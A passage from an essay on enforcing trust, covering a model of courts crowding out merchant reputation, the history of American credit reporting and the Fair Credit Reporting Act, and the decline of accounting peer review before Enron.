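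Judges in a public court know less about the trade than the traders do, so they rule for a wronged trader only with probability t, but that probability does not depend on how far apart the two sides are. Suing costs c, win or lose. A victim who wins receives enough to leave him as well off as an honest deal would have.

In the authors' numerical example, an honest deal gives each side 1 × e^(vX). A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 1.4 × e^(vX), and the partner loses 0.5 × e^(vX). Damages must therefore be 1.5 × e^(vX), to cover both the loss and the missing profit. With t = 0.45 and c = 1, suing pays when

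0.45 × 1.5 × e^(vX) ≥ 1

which means that e^(vX) must be at least 1.48, and vX at least about 0.39. Below that, a victim loses money by suing and everyone knows it, so the court deters nobody. Above it, a cheat expects to pay 0.675 × e^(vX) in damages in order to gain 0.4 × e^(vX), and he behaves.

The court protects a deal only if vX is at least 0.39, where X is the distance between the two traders. If v is 0.4, X must be at least about 0.98, so the court protects only deals between traders on almost opposite sides of the circle. If v rises to 1 while the court's skill and price stay the same, it protects every deal at a distance of 0.39 or more.

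The community's limit is the distance X at which a trader's immediate gain from cheating, 0.4 × e^(vX), equals the trade he expects to lose next period, weighted at 0.6. When v is 1, the expected loss is 0.6 at any distance, while the gain rises from 0.4 with the closest partner to 0.6 at X = 0.41. Beyond that distance, the gain exceeds the expected loss. When v is 0.4, the limit is 0.35.

| Which deals are safe? | v = 0.4 | v = 1 |
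|---|---|---|
| Community alone | Distance up to 0.35 | Distance up to 0.41 |
| Court alone | Distance of 0.98 or more | Distance of 0.39 or more |
| Community, once the court exists | Distance up to about 0.33 | None |
| Deals with no protection, once the court exists | Between 0.33 and 0.98 | Nearer than 0.39 |

Gossip protects modest deals between people with mutual acquaintances, while courts protect deals big enough to be worth a lawsuit. As v rises, the range in which courts work spreads inwards from the far side of the circle.

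### How courts weaken reputation

The third row of the table shows crowding out, the weakening of reputational punishment once courts become available. With v at 1 and no court, the community keeps traders honest up to a distance of 0.41. Once the court exists, the community keeps nobody honest, even though people gossip as much as before.

Courts can weaken private reputation systems because refusing to deal with a cheat is a precaution as well as a punishment. Suppose Ralph has cheated a neighbour, and Anne, who lives far away and has heard about it, has a valuable deal to offer him. Without a court, she turns him down because he might cheat her too. With a court, she can accept, since the deal is large enough for her to sue over and Ralph knows it, so he loses nothing from his bad reputation. In the example, the expected loss from cheating even the closest neighbour falls from 0.6 to about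 0.31, which is less than the gain of 0.4. Small deals between neighbours, which no one would take to court, then have no protection. At v = 1, these make up just over half of all meetings in the model.

Reputation does not harm courts in the same way. Gossip makes no difference where a court already deters cheating, and it helps where the court is unreliable. Suppose a court finds for wronged traders only one time in four. On a deal large enough to sue over, a cheat expects to pay 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375, for every 0.4 he gains, leaving aside his own legal costs. That is not quite enough to deter him, but a small risk of losing the next customer makes up the difference.

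The crowding out in this example may be overstated. When Masten and Prüfer calculate what a cheat would lose, they count trade with every possible partner on the circle, including partners too distant for the community to support trade with them without a court. At v = 1, these distant partners are almost exactly the ones whom the court later makes willing to deal with a cheat, so most of the loss that the court removes was trade that would not have happened. If the cheat's losses include only partners who would have traded with him, the same numbers leave the community unable to support any trade at v = 1, with or without a court. Courts can still crowd out community enforcement, but only if some people would have traded with an honest Ralph on his reputation alone and will now trade with a dishonest one because they can sue.

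The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay suggested in 1963 that a business partner who brings up his legal rights signals a lack of trust, which makes cooperation harder. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) finds the reverse conflict, in which community punishment weakens official punishment. It models a group of ordinary producers and a few enforcers, such as police or judges, who make a personal sacrifice whenever they punish someone. Enforcers are willing to do so because they benefit from cooperation, which would collapse if they shirked. If everyone also stopped cooperating after each offence, enforcers would have less to protect and would punish less. When enforcers are effective, the best arrangement is therefore for them to punish an offender once, after which everyone cooperates as before. Adding some shunning is best when enforcers are less effective.

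Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result describes the best arrangement a society could reach, and societies do not always reach it. In both models, though, strong official enforcement and heavy shunning combine poorly, and weak official enforcement needs help from the community.

International arbitration is one way to combine private rulings with state enforcement. Merchants from different countries can have a private arbitrator decide their dispute, and national courts will enforce the award under a 1958 United Nations convention, which 149 of the 193 member states had adopted by 2014. How much arbitration depends on those courts is disputed. *One More Time With Feeling*, a defence of private commercial order, rejects the claim that arbitration always takes place in the "shadow of the state".

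### Ships and cargoes

To apply the model to Europe, Masten and Prüfer have to show that v rose, meaning that trade with distant and unfamiliar partners became more valuable relative to local trade. They cannot measure v, so they use what ships could carry as a proxy.

Between about the fifth and ninth centuries, long-distance trade was dangerous and small in scale. The best investments were local, such as mills, churches and fortifications, and a lord usually directed them. When trade revived, merchants carried goods worth a lot for their weight, because nothing else paid for the voyage. In the Mediterranean these included spices, silk, furs and slaves, and in the north mainly wax, furs, wine and cloth. Because the range of goods, ports and fairs was limited, merchants tended to deal with people who shared their knowledge and acquaintances. In the model this is a low positive v, where the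 community does well.

The largest early medieval merchant ships carried less than 75 tons. Around 1180 to 1200, shipbuilders began running horizontal beams through the side planking, which made larger and sturdier hulls possible. Maximum capacity roughly doubled by the end of the twelfth century. After more improvements in the fifteenth century, it reached at least 500 tons in northern Europe and more than 1,000 in the Mediterranean by 1600. Between 1150 and 1400, heavy, cheap goods such as stone, timber, pottery and grain went from occasional to regular cargoes.

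The English crown also licensed more than 300 new markets between 1200 and 1349 in 21 counties alone, and two-thirds of them survived into the sixteenth century. Most were inland and had little direct connection to long-distance trade, so they are weaker evidence than the ships, although markets on the coast and along rivers grew especially fast. A merchant with a bigger ship and more ports to choose from had more reason to deal with people outside his usual circle, where gossip was least useful and courts were most useful.

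The evidence on transport costs is less clear-cut. Edwards and Ogilvie cite research showing that trade between Italy and north-western Europe became more expensive when it moved from land to sea in the fourteenth century. The land route from Venice to Bruges was about a fifth as long as the sea route, and ships were not yet good enough to make up the difference. Merchants went by sea because war had made the roads dangerous. By the mid-fifteenth century, the fighting had eased and international fairs were reviving along the overland routes. Munro likewise builds on a thesis that European trade shifted from land to sea and then back.

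This undermines any simple story in which cheaper shipping steadily brought distant traders together. Masten and Prüfer allow for interruptions by war and plague, but claim a long-run trend. Their best evidence also concerns different goods. Spices and fine cloth were valuable enough to carry over the Alps, but the new bulk cargoes of the northern seas were not. Bigger ships may therefore have opened up new trade in grain and timber even while luxury goods were becoming more expensive to transport.

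The timing is a bigger problem. The counts of Champagne had appointed fair-wardens by the 1170s, before the new ships had made much difference, while English common-law judges did not accept merchant custom as law until the later seventeenth century. A rising v may explain the direction of the change, but not why it came centuries earlier in Champagne than in England.

Merchants may never have relied on ostracism as much as the model assumes. Masten and Prüfer reviewed the literature and found "surprisingly thin documentary support" for the claim that fear of ostracism made merchants obey their courts. They suggest that the threat may have worked so well that nobody needed to carry it out. That is possible, but we would expect the same gap in the records if the threat had never existed. The work of the abbot's bailiffs at St Ives points to the second explanation.

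### China and India

Asia is a useful comparison because sea trade in south-east Asian waters also grew strongly from the tenth century to the mid-thirteenth, and again from about 1400. Merchants there also relied on private institutions. Chinese traders organised themselves by family, then by home region and occupation, and used middlemen who guaranteed contracts. Indian merchants had assemblies that ran markets, and brotherhoods of long-distance traders.

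State courts eventually took over much of this work in Europe, but mostly did not in China and India. Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), Chinese merchants wrote contracts but seldom took them to court. This difference counts heavily against the argument from state power. Large, unified empires ruled much of China and India for long periods while European governments were still small and weak, so if strong states naturally absorbed merchants' disputes, the shift should have happened first in Asia.

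Masten and Prüfer attribute the difference to the kind of trade. China and India have large interiors, so more goods had to go overland, at much greater cost. Even the largest rivers of peninsular India were navigable for little more than a hundred miles. Asian ships also stayed small. At the end of the sixteenth century, when the largest European cargo ships were reaching 1,000 tons, Chinese vessels typically carried between 20 and 200. Indian ships and cargoes changed little before the seventeenth century, with gold and horses coming in and textiles and spices going out. In the model, v stayed low in Asia, and merchant communities continued to enforce agreements well enough.

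The usual rival explanation is that Asian kinship groups enforced promises better than anything Europe had. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a trade that changes little over centuries also gives families time to build trust and connections.

India's later history supports the model less strongly than it first appears to. The East India Company brought contracts under English law to its trading stations at Bombay, Madras and Calcutta, and English-style courts later undermined the older tribunals. Masten and Prüfer take this as the delayed effect of a change in trade. But the courts arrived with a foreign power that had come to govern as well as to trade. Trade and state power therefore changed together, and we cannot tell which of them moved disputes into court. China is a cleaner test, but an unfinished one. It began to build a European-style legal system late in the Qing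 period, and the Communist revolution cut the process short. The model predicts that as China's trade grows, its businesses will rely more on courts and less on *guanxi*, the personal connections long used in Chinese business deals.

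## Credit reporting, from private ledgers to the Fair Credit Reporting Act

In Masten and Prüfer's model, courts take over when traders deal with people too far away for gossip to reach. American wholesalers in the 1830s sold cloth on credit from New York to shopkeepers hundreds of miles away, but the courts gave them little help. Debt law varied from state to state, and Peter Earling recalled in an 1890 credit manual that collection laws, though severe in some states, had been of practically no use to creditors. The wholesalers turned instead to a company that gathered information about people's reputations by mail and sold it.

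### The Mercantile Agency

Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist whose business had failed in the financial panic of 1837, opened the Mercantile Agency in New York in 1841. Bunk's *Rate the Room* recounts that, to attract customers, he invited merchants to bring a list of their bad debts and check each debtor's standing in his records at the time the goods were shipped. By that August he had 133 subscribers, most of them in the cloth trade. According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency*, the firm had offices in eighteen American cities by 1861.

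The Agency relied on a correspondent in each town, usually a lawyer, who reported on the local shops by letter. Clerks in New York copied his reports into ledgers, and subscribers paid a flat fee, scaled to their income, to learn their contents. Harvard now holds 2,522 of these handwritten volumes. According to Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports*, the entries cover how long a business had been running, what it was worth, where its owners' money came from and sometimes what people thought of them.

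Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage (2014), in *The Untold History of Transparency*, explain that the lawyers worked for free because they expected paid work in return, since a wholesaler whose customer stopped paying needed someone local to collect the debt. This kept the Agency's costs down but gave small-town lawyers power over their neighbours' credit. In 1890 the Minter brothers, merchants in Sedalia, Missouri, replaced their lawyer, William Parmerlee, who was also the local correspondent of Bradstreet, the Agency's main rival. Parmerlee boasted that he would have them "under the ground" within ninety days and began sending in bad reports. Creditors called off their loans. One of the brothers took the firm's accounts to Bradstreet's managers in New York, but the rumours kept coming back, and the brothers did not win their lawsuit until 1903.

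A subscriber who asked about a particular shop received a confidential answer, written or spoken. From 1859 (the date in SNAC's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc*), the Agency also printed a Reference Book that graded each firm on its capital and its credit, and it later sent out update sheets between editions. The printed grades were lenient. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage found that, of about 140 firms they looked up in Columbus, Ohio, in the 1886 edition, 53 per cent had "Good" credit and only 12 per cent had "Limited", the lowest grade. When the news about a firm was bad, the update sheet read "call at office", which subscribers learned to take as a warning.

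The system had critics from the start. In an 1876 book, Thomas Francis Meagher compared the agencies to the Spanish Inquisition and showed that different firms gave very different figures for the same shop's capital. A modern study of the ratings for 1875 to 1877, cited by Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage, found that they predicted later business failures only some of the time. Shopkeepers could do little to correct a mistake. They had no right to see their own reports, according to *Clarke has obtained Reports*, a paper on merchants' attempts to get round the secrecy.

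### Libel and the confidential report

A shopkeeper who did find out about a false report could sue for libel. The agencies claimed qualified privilege, a legal defence that has long protected someone who gives an honest warning in confidence to a person with a good reason to hear it, as when one merchant asks another whether a customer pays his bills. Even if the warning is wrong, the customer can win only by proving malice. The agencies argued that they were doing the same thing for a fee.

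Tappan lost the first big case, *Beardsley et al. v. Tappan* (Circuit Court, S.D. New York, 1851). An entry in his books from July 1848 said that a firm in Norwalk, Ohio, had been sued and that one partner's wife had reportedly filed for divorce. The partner, John Beardsley, came to New York, found that merchants were reluctant to trust him and traced the story to Tappan's books. The judge told the jury that Tappan might have had a privilege if he had spoken to each merchant alone, but that it did not extend to his clerks, who could read the book. The jury awarded $10,000.

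This rule would have made the business impossible, since nobody could run a national agency without clerks. The same court refused Tappan a new trial in 1867. In that ruling, Justice Samuel Nelson worried that legalising such agencies would place one part of the business community under "an organized system of espionage and inquisition" run for the benefit of another, though he admitted that banning them might unfairly restrict inquiries about customers who wanted credit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but only because the trial judge had let the jury hear the record of Beardsley's divorce.

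New York's highest court took a more practical view in *Ormsby v. Douglass* (1868). A subscriber who held a note endorsed by a man named Ormsby asked the Agency about him. The Agency's owner reluctantly told the subscriber what was on file, including an accusation of a crime, but refused to put it in writing. The court held that the answer was privileged because the subscriber had a real interest in knowing, the owner had answered in good faith, and Ormsby had no proof of malice.

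Three years later, in *Sunderlin v. Bradstreet* (1871), the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, set the limit. Bradstreet had printed a damaging notice about the Sunderlin firm in a weekly sheet sent to about 10,000 subscribers, most of whom had no dealings with the firm. Bradstreet pointed out that the notice was in a numerical code, but the judges replied that this made no difference because every subscriber had the key. Bradstreet therefore had to prove that the notice was true or pay damages.

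Other courts mostly made the same distinction. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage found 28 libel cases against the agencies between 1851 and 1916. In 18 of them, they could identify both the kind of report that caused the dispute and the judge's ruling on privilege.

| Kind of report | Cases | Judge found a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential answer to a subscriber | 11 | 9 |
| Printed update sheet | 6 | 0 |
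| Printed reference book | 1 | 0 |

Two courts, in Georgia and Idaho, refused to protect even confidential answers. The Minters and one other merchant also overcame the privilege by proving malice.

These figures contradict an older history in which American judges recognised the agencies' usefulness and gradually protected all their work. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage trace that history to lawyers who worked for the agencies or sympathised with them. They acknowledge that their own count is also biased, because the agencies chose which cases to fight. Lawyers for R.G. Dun, the successor to Tappan's Agency, settled many disputes quietly, pursued cases they expected to win and had favourable judgments reprinted in law journals. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how many merchants suffered from false reports.

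Libel law did, however, shape the reports that agencies sold. It discouraged them from printing harsh judgments that a shopkeeper might see but protected those they passed on in private, so an agency was safest when the person it reported on never found out.

### Reports on everyone

The first consumer credit bureaus appeared in 1870. Lauer (2008), in *The Good Consumer*, shows that retailers copied the mercantile agencies, but pooled records of what each customer had bought on credit and whether he had paid, rather than asking a lawyer about him. Retail credit managers formed a national association in 1912 and had a national network of bureaus by 1940.

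Character still counted, often for more than income, so a poor customer with a good name could get credit when a rich gambler could not. Credit managers spoke of the "three C's" of character, capital and capacity (roughly, the ability to earn), and a 1951 manual from the leading national organisation ranked character first.

Consumer credit also affected far more people than business credit did. A 1971 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, puts American consumer debt at less than $6 billion in 1945 and more than $116 billion in 1969. By then credit bureaus held files on more than 110 million people, and in 1967 they issued over 97 million reports.

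Some companies collected more than payment records. The Retail Credit Company of Atlanta mainly served insurers, as Judge Schnackenberg noted in a 1964 appeal involving the company. Its investigators interviewed a person's neighbours, colleagues and acquaintances about his habits, morals and way of life, and insurers and employers used the answers to decide whether to insure or hire him.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair business practices, later brought a case against the company, which changed its name to Equifax before the case was decided. According to the initial decision in the FTC's *Equifax Inc* (1980), the company's own time study in 1973 found that an ordinary life or car insurance report took about half an hour. Investigators had to finish a set number of reports while also asking enough questions to turn up damaging information, and many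 could not do both. One admitted that he had not interviewed about three-quarters of the people he listed as sources, and another that he had invented sources in 10 to 20 per cent of his reports on one run.

The company dismissed investigators it caught faking reports, and many others did their work honestly within normal hours. Investigators seldom invented sources when they had found something bad, so most of the faked reports probably contained nothing negative. Those reports cheated the insurers who had paid for the work. But the decision concluded that the workload had led to inaccurate reports and that the company's supervision had failed to prevent the faking.

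The people in the files knew very little about any of this. In its 2003 testimony to Congress, *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the FTC recalled that bureaus' contracts had forbidden lenders to show people their own reports. Someone who managed to see a file had no formal way to challenge it. If he sued for libel, the bureau could claim the privilege that judges had developed for the mercantile agencies. By 1971, only Georgia and Idaho had refused to recognize that privilege.

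### The CBS test and the road to legislation

Congress began holding hearings on credit bureaus in 1968. On 17 March 1969, CBS News broadcast a test of how carefully the bureaus guarded their files. Its reporters had invented a company, rented a mailbox and printed the company's name on stationery. They chose names at random from telephone books and wrote to twenty bureaus, saying the company wanted to give these people credit. Ten sent reports without asking questions.

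Between these scenes, CBS showed the executive director of the bureaus' trade association, the Associated Credit Bureaus of America, assuring viewers that only legitimate lenders could get a report and that bureaus checked any customer they did not know. Twenty bureaus is a small sample but enough to show that the industry's voluntary rule was unreliable. Under the rule, a bureau was supposed to delay a paying customer to protect a stranger. If the bureau ignored it, the stranger would probably never find out, and so could not complain or take his business elsewhere.

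In March 1970 a House subcommittee asked for the Federal Reserve's views on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A draft reply enclosed with *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Cardon, 1970) noted that many credit reporting firms already had voluntary procedures for correcting errors. The draft took no position on whether regulation would be worth its cost.

The Senate Banking Committee had already explained why such procedures were not enough. It listed seven problems, several of which would defeat even a well-run complaints system. People did not know that a bad report had hurt them. Those who knew could not see their files, and those who saw them had trouble getting errors corrected. Bureaus failed to keep information confidential, collected gossip about people's private lives that had little relevance, let court records go out of date, and held old failings against people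 who had since reformed.

The Federal Reserve did not want to enforce a law either. One House proposal would have required it to review credit bureaus' questionnaires and decide whether each question was relevant and whether it invaded privacy too much. The Federal Reserve's draft reply objected that this would mean judging an almost unlimited number of individual situations. The final Act does not include this test.

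The credit industry helped redraft the Senate bill during months of negotiations. The Senate passed its version in November 1969. Shortly before Congress adjourned in 1970, senators attached it to an unrelated bill about bank records, which annoyed some members of the House. The Fair Credit Reporting Act became law on 26 October 1970 and took effect on 25 April 1971.

### What the Act requires

Suppose a department store refuses Ruth a charge account because of a credit report. Under the 1970 Act, the store has to tell her that a report played a part and give her the name and address of the bureau. If she asks, the bureau has to tell her the "nature and substance" of everything in her file except medical records. It also has to tell her where the information came from and who has received a report on her in the past six months, or two years if the report was for a job. She pays nothing if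 she asks within thirty days of the store's notice. The bureau has to provide trained staff to explain the file, but it need not let her hold it. She may bring someone with her.

Ruth finds an unpaid bill on her credit report that she says isn't hers. The bureau has to look into it again unless it has good reason to think her complaint is frivolous. If the item is wrong or the bureau can't verify it, the bureau has to delete it and, if she asks, notify recent recipients of the report. If the bureau keeps the item, she can add a statement disputing it, and later reports that mention the bill have to include her statement. The bureau may limit the statement to a hundred words if it helps her write it. According to a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, bureaus have some reason to delete a disputed item simply to avoid sending out the statement.

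Under the 1970 act, a bureau could not report most negative information after seven years, or a bankruptcy after fourteen, though it could keep the old items in its files. The limits did not apply when someone sought $50,000 or more of credit or insurance, or a job that paid $20,000 or more, which were large sums at the time.

The Act lets bureaus supply reports for decisions about personal credit, insurance, jobs and government licences or benefits, for reviewing or collecting an existing account, and for any other "legitimate business need" in a transaction with the person the report describes. They may also supply a report in response to a court order or on that person's written instructions. Bureaus must check who new customers are and why they want reports, a step that half the bureaus in the CBS test had skipped. Anyone who gets a report under false pretences can go to prison for up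 to a year.

Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", but they don't have to be right every time. If a careful bureau sends out a false report about Ruth, and a store with careful procedures accidentally fails to tell her about it, neither owes her anything.

A company that orders an investigative report, based on interviews with a person's neighbours, must tell that person within three days that an investigation may take place, and must describe its scope if asked. The person has no right to learn which neighbours were interviewed. A bureau must verify damaging gossip again before using it in a second investigative report, unless it received the gossip within the previous three months.

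**Lawsuits and enforcement.** If a bureau or a store breaks the Act through negligence, Ruth can recover her losses and her lawyer's fees. A court can also award punitive damages for a deliberate breach. The Senate had wanted companies to be liable only for gross negligence, but the House negotiators insisted on ordinary negligence. The FTC enforces the Act along with eight other public bodies, each responsible for the firms it already supervises. Congress did not give the FTC power to write binding rules under the Act in 1970, so FTC staff published opinions instead.

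In return, the Act protected the industry from some lawsuits. A consumer who learns what is in her file through the Act's disclosures cannot sue the bureau for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence unless the information was false and the bureau meant to hurt her. She can still sue for a breach of the Act itself. The limit on defamation claims took little away from consumers in most states, where they already had to prove malice, but it removed a real right in Georgia and Idaho, where they did not.

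Nineteenth-century judges had protected a credit agency as long as it kept its reports confidential, but under the 1970 Act a bureau gained legal protection by telling people what information it held on them.

### The record-keeper's other public

Lenders still relied on reputation after the Fair Credit Reporting Act took effect in 1971. Shops and banks kept voluntarily reporting their customers' payments, private bureaus kept compiling the files, and each lender decided for itself whom to refuse. Congress regulated how the bureaus did their work, but it set no standard for a good borrower and no penalty for failing to repay. In American auditing, by contrast, a public board eventually took over the inspection of audit firms.

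Lenders pay for credit reports, and their interests differ from those of the people described in them. Suppose a lender makes $10 on a good loan and loses $100 on a bad one. It breaks even if it turns away ten good borrowers to avoid one bad loan. Lenders will soon complain to a bureau that leaves out a real default. But if the bureau blames an innocent person for somebody else's default, the lender loses only $10 in profit, while that person may lose a job or a home. Lenders do want accurate reports, since they make money by lending, but they have much less reason than the borrower to care about this kind of mistake.

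In the model of a private judge by Milgrom and colleagues, no trader is stuck with a bad record as long as the judge is honest, because he can clear it by paying what he owes. But paying his own debts doesn't help a person whose credit file lists someone else's. He needs a right against the record-keeper, and he can't use commercial pressure to get one because he isn't its customer.

Reports on businesses fell largely outside the Act. The Senate committee stated that the bill did not cover them, and the Act defines a consumer as "an individual". Congress may have left them out because a business can do more to protect itself. By the early twentieth century, Lauer notes, suppliers could insist on a signed financial statement from a business that wanted credit, so the business had some say in what its creditors knew. Many firms also bought reports on other firms, which made them the agencies'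 customers as well as their subjects.

The Minters' thirteen years in court suggest that this protection is weak for a small firm. A New York judge seems to have thought so too in September 1971. Dun & Bradstreet, formed by the merger of the two old rivals, had included outdated information in a report on a corporation with a single shareholder. The judge accepted that the Act did not apply but still ordered the company to delete the information, because the Act's policy was that outdated information should not be used against an individual.

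The FTC's staff also tried to stop bureaus from using the exemption as a loophole. They considered an entire report on a business to be a consumer report if it included information the bureau had collected to judge the owner's personal credit. Under this reading, a consumer bureau that also reported on businesses had to follow the Act throughout or run a separate operation with its own files. The staff relied on the words "collected in whole or in part" in the Act's definition of a consumer report, which most commentators had overlooked.

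### The record since 1971

The FTC brought its first cases in 1972. One was against the Credit Bureau of Lorain, which had not required its members to certify that they had a permitted reason for seeing reports. The FTC (2020) reviewed its cases on the Act's fiftieth anniversary, and they show the same few failures recurring in new forms. In 1991 the agency accused the bureau TRW of mixing different people's records in one file. In 2000 it ordered Trans Union to stop selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files. ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million in compensation in 2006, after a breach that affected 163,000 people. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had failed to check who its customers were, the same failure CBS had found when it tested the bureaus in 1969.

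Congress has made two major revisions to the Act. The original regulated the bureaus tightly and the users of reports lightly, but it placed no duties on the lenders who supplied the information, so a bureau could follow its procedures while a careless lender kept sending it the same mistake. In 1996 Congress gave these suppliers duties and required bureaus to finish investigating disputes within thirty days. In 2003 it gave everyone a free report each year from the national bureaus, along with a national fraud-alert system and other protections against identity theft. The free report lets people find an error before a lender turns them down, whereas the 1970 Act mostly relied on the refusal to alert them.

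The 2003 law also told the FTC to study how accurate credit reports were. The results, published in 2013, showed that one consumer in five had an error on at least one of their three national bureau reports. That is a high rate for records that had been subject to an accuracy rule for more than forty years. But it includes errors of any size, so it doesn't measure how many people paid more for a loan because of one. Nobody had made a comparable measurement before 1970, so the study can't show whether the Act made reports more accurate.

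The Act clearly made it possible for people to find mistakes in their files and have them corrected, though they have to make the effort themselves. The FTC has described the right to dispute information as one of the Act's "self-enforcing elements", and therefore treats consumer education as vital. People who never check their files, or who give up after the first refusal, benefit less from the Act.

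Public enforcement has grown too. In 2010 Congress gave a second agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a share of the enforcement work, and over the following decade the FTC brought more than thirty cases. Many were against companies that did not look like credit bureaus. Spokeo, which sold profiles built partly from social media, paid $800,000 in 2012 after the FTC alleged that its sales to recruiters made it a consumer reporting agency. RealPage, whose software screened tenants for landlords, paid $3 million in 2018. According to the FTC, it had not taken reasonable steps to match records to the right people, and some applicants' reports had included other people's criminal records.

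## American auditing, from self-regulation to a public board

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. The usual opinion is that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", meaning the auditor believes they contain no error big enough to mislead an investor. The auditor reaches this judgment by testing a sample of transactions, asking some customers to confirm what they owe and watching part of the stock count, so it isn't a guarantee.

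Investors rely on an auditor's judgment because they can't inspect the books themselves, but the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Unlike a lender who buys a credit report to learn about a bad borrower, a manager who buys an audit may have something to hide. The same conflict arises when an AI developer hires its own outside auditor. The auditor's main reason to be strict is his reputation, because companies would have little reason to pay for his opinions if investors stopped believing them.

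This resembles the cloth seller's position. The business at risk is future audit fees, and the weak point is again p, the chance that anyone finds out. An investor who reads a clean opinion can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, and if the company stays solvent she will probably never know. From 1977 American auditors tried to address this through peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. Peer review was the core of the profession's self-regulation, under which accountants set their own rules and checked their own members. Congress replaced this system with a public board in 2002.

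### Audits by law, standards by the profession

The state created much of the demand for audits. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Charles Bowsher, who chaired the body that oversaw peer review, told the Senate Banking Committee in March 2002 that these laws set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies that sold stock to the public to have an independent audit every year.

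Congress left the auditors mostly alone. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, a leading New York accountant, argued that private firms should do the audits rather than government officials. Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." State boards licensed accountants, and the SEC could act against a bad auditor. But the profession's national association, now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards and disciplined its own members.

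For decades the Institute could respond to a scandal by tightening its rules. In 1938 investigators discovered that managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. The auditors had checked the paperwork but hadn't looked in the warehouses, because the standards of the time didn't require it. In 1939 the profession made inventory counts and letters asking customers to confirm what they owed a normal part of an audit, and Congress left the reform to the profession.

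The failures of the 1960s and 1970s did more damage. In 1968 a federal jury convicted three accountants over their audit of Continental Vending, whose president had been taking money out of the company. The Penn Central railroad collapsed in 1970, in the largest American bankruptcy since the 1930s. In 1973 investigators found that Equity Funding, a financial company, had made up tens of thousands of life insurance policies. A Senate inquiry then revealed that large companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the payments from their auditors.

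By 1976 members of both houses of Congress were asking whether auditors needed federal regulation. A staff study for Senator Lee Metcalf's subcommittee recommended that the government write auditing standards itself, and Metcalf held hearings in 1977. In 1978 Representative John Moss proposed a statutory body to register and discipline the auditors of public companies.

The Institute had already acted in 1977. In consultation with the SEC, it set up a section for firms that audited public companies, required the section's members to undergo peer review, and created the Public Oversight Board to represent the public interest. Bowsher described the package as an alternative to legislation. Researchers call voluntary action that heads off a law "forestalling." Moss's bill never became law, and forestalling seems to have worked here for a quarter of a century.

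Some officials had doubts from the start. John Burton, a former SEC chief accountant, warned a House committee in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "a process of mutual back scratching". Harold Williams, then SEC chairman, said that the Public Oversight Board would be credible only if it was independent and willing to criticise the firms in public.

### How a peer review worked

Suppose an accounting firm called Adams audits several public companies. Every three years it hires another firm, Baker, to review it. Baker must have a clean report from its own latest review. Its team studies Adams's quality controls, such as how the firm trains its staff and checks their work, and reads the files from a sample of audits. Baker then writes a report with an overall opinion, which may be clean, modified or adverse. A committee of volunteer accountants can reject Baker as a reviewer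 and can order Adams to fix what Baker finds. The Public Oversight Board oversees the process, and the SEC looks at some of the paperwork.

The section had about 1,300 member firms, which together audited more than 99 per cent of American companies registered with the SEC, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Bowsher believed that the early reviews had led to real improvements in quality control at both large and small firms. That is plausible, because reviewers who do the same work every day know where to look for problems.

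Under the profession's peer review programme, each audit firm chose and paid its own reviewer. In 2000 the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the Public Oversight Board had set up at the SEC's request, proposed that reviewers treat the Board as their main client, so that they would work for the public's representative instead of the firm under review. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants refused, saying that one of its own committees ran the programme. The five largest firms also reviewed each other, so their reviewers had little independence from the firms they reviewed.

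The panel thought the quality-control standards were so general that a firm with weak practices could still get a clean report. Reviewers also skipped any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit or an investigation, and those were the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

A separate committee looked into those cases to decide whether the firm's quality controls needed fixing. It normally had no access to the auditors' working papers or to the people who had done the audit, and it didn't publish the fixes it ordered. If it suspected an individual auditor of breaking professional standards, it referred him to the Institute's ethics division.

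The ethics division couldn't force anyone to testify or hand over documents. It also had no legal power to keep its files confidential, so it waited until any lawsuit or official investigation was over, which generally took two or three years. Its own investigation then took another eighteen months on average. After about four years, the worst it could do was expel the auditor from the Institute, since only a state board could take away his licence.

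After the panel's report, the section required that during this wait firms part with an accused partner, take him off public company audits or supervise him closely. The rule still applied if he moved to another member firm, but not if he joined a firm outside the section.

The accounting firms also paid for the Public Oversight Board, through their membership dues. In 2000 the section cut off money to stop the Board from checking whether the largest firms were obeying the independence rules, which, among other things, bar auditors from owning shares in their clients. The Board got a formal charter in February 2001, along with a $5.2 million cap on its yearly budget. The SEC's former chief accountant told GAO that the SEC's chairman had accepted the cap to get the firms to agree to a charter.

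The Board's members thought they could do their job within the cap, which was more than 50 per cent above their regular budget. They and the panel also expected publicity to protect them, since the firms wouldn't want a quarrel over money to become public. This relied on the firms' concern for their reputations, but the firms had already shown in 2000 that they were willing to risk a public quarrel.

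GAO concluded that the system was fragmented and poorly coordinated, and that the public widely regarded its discipline as ineffective. The Public Oversight Board had closed by the time GAO published these findings in May 2002.

### Enron, Andersen and WorldCom

Enron, a Texas energy company, had used partnerships run by its executives to hide debts and losses. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had given Enron's accounts a clean opinion every year.

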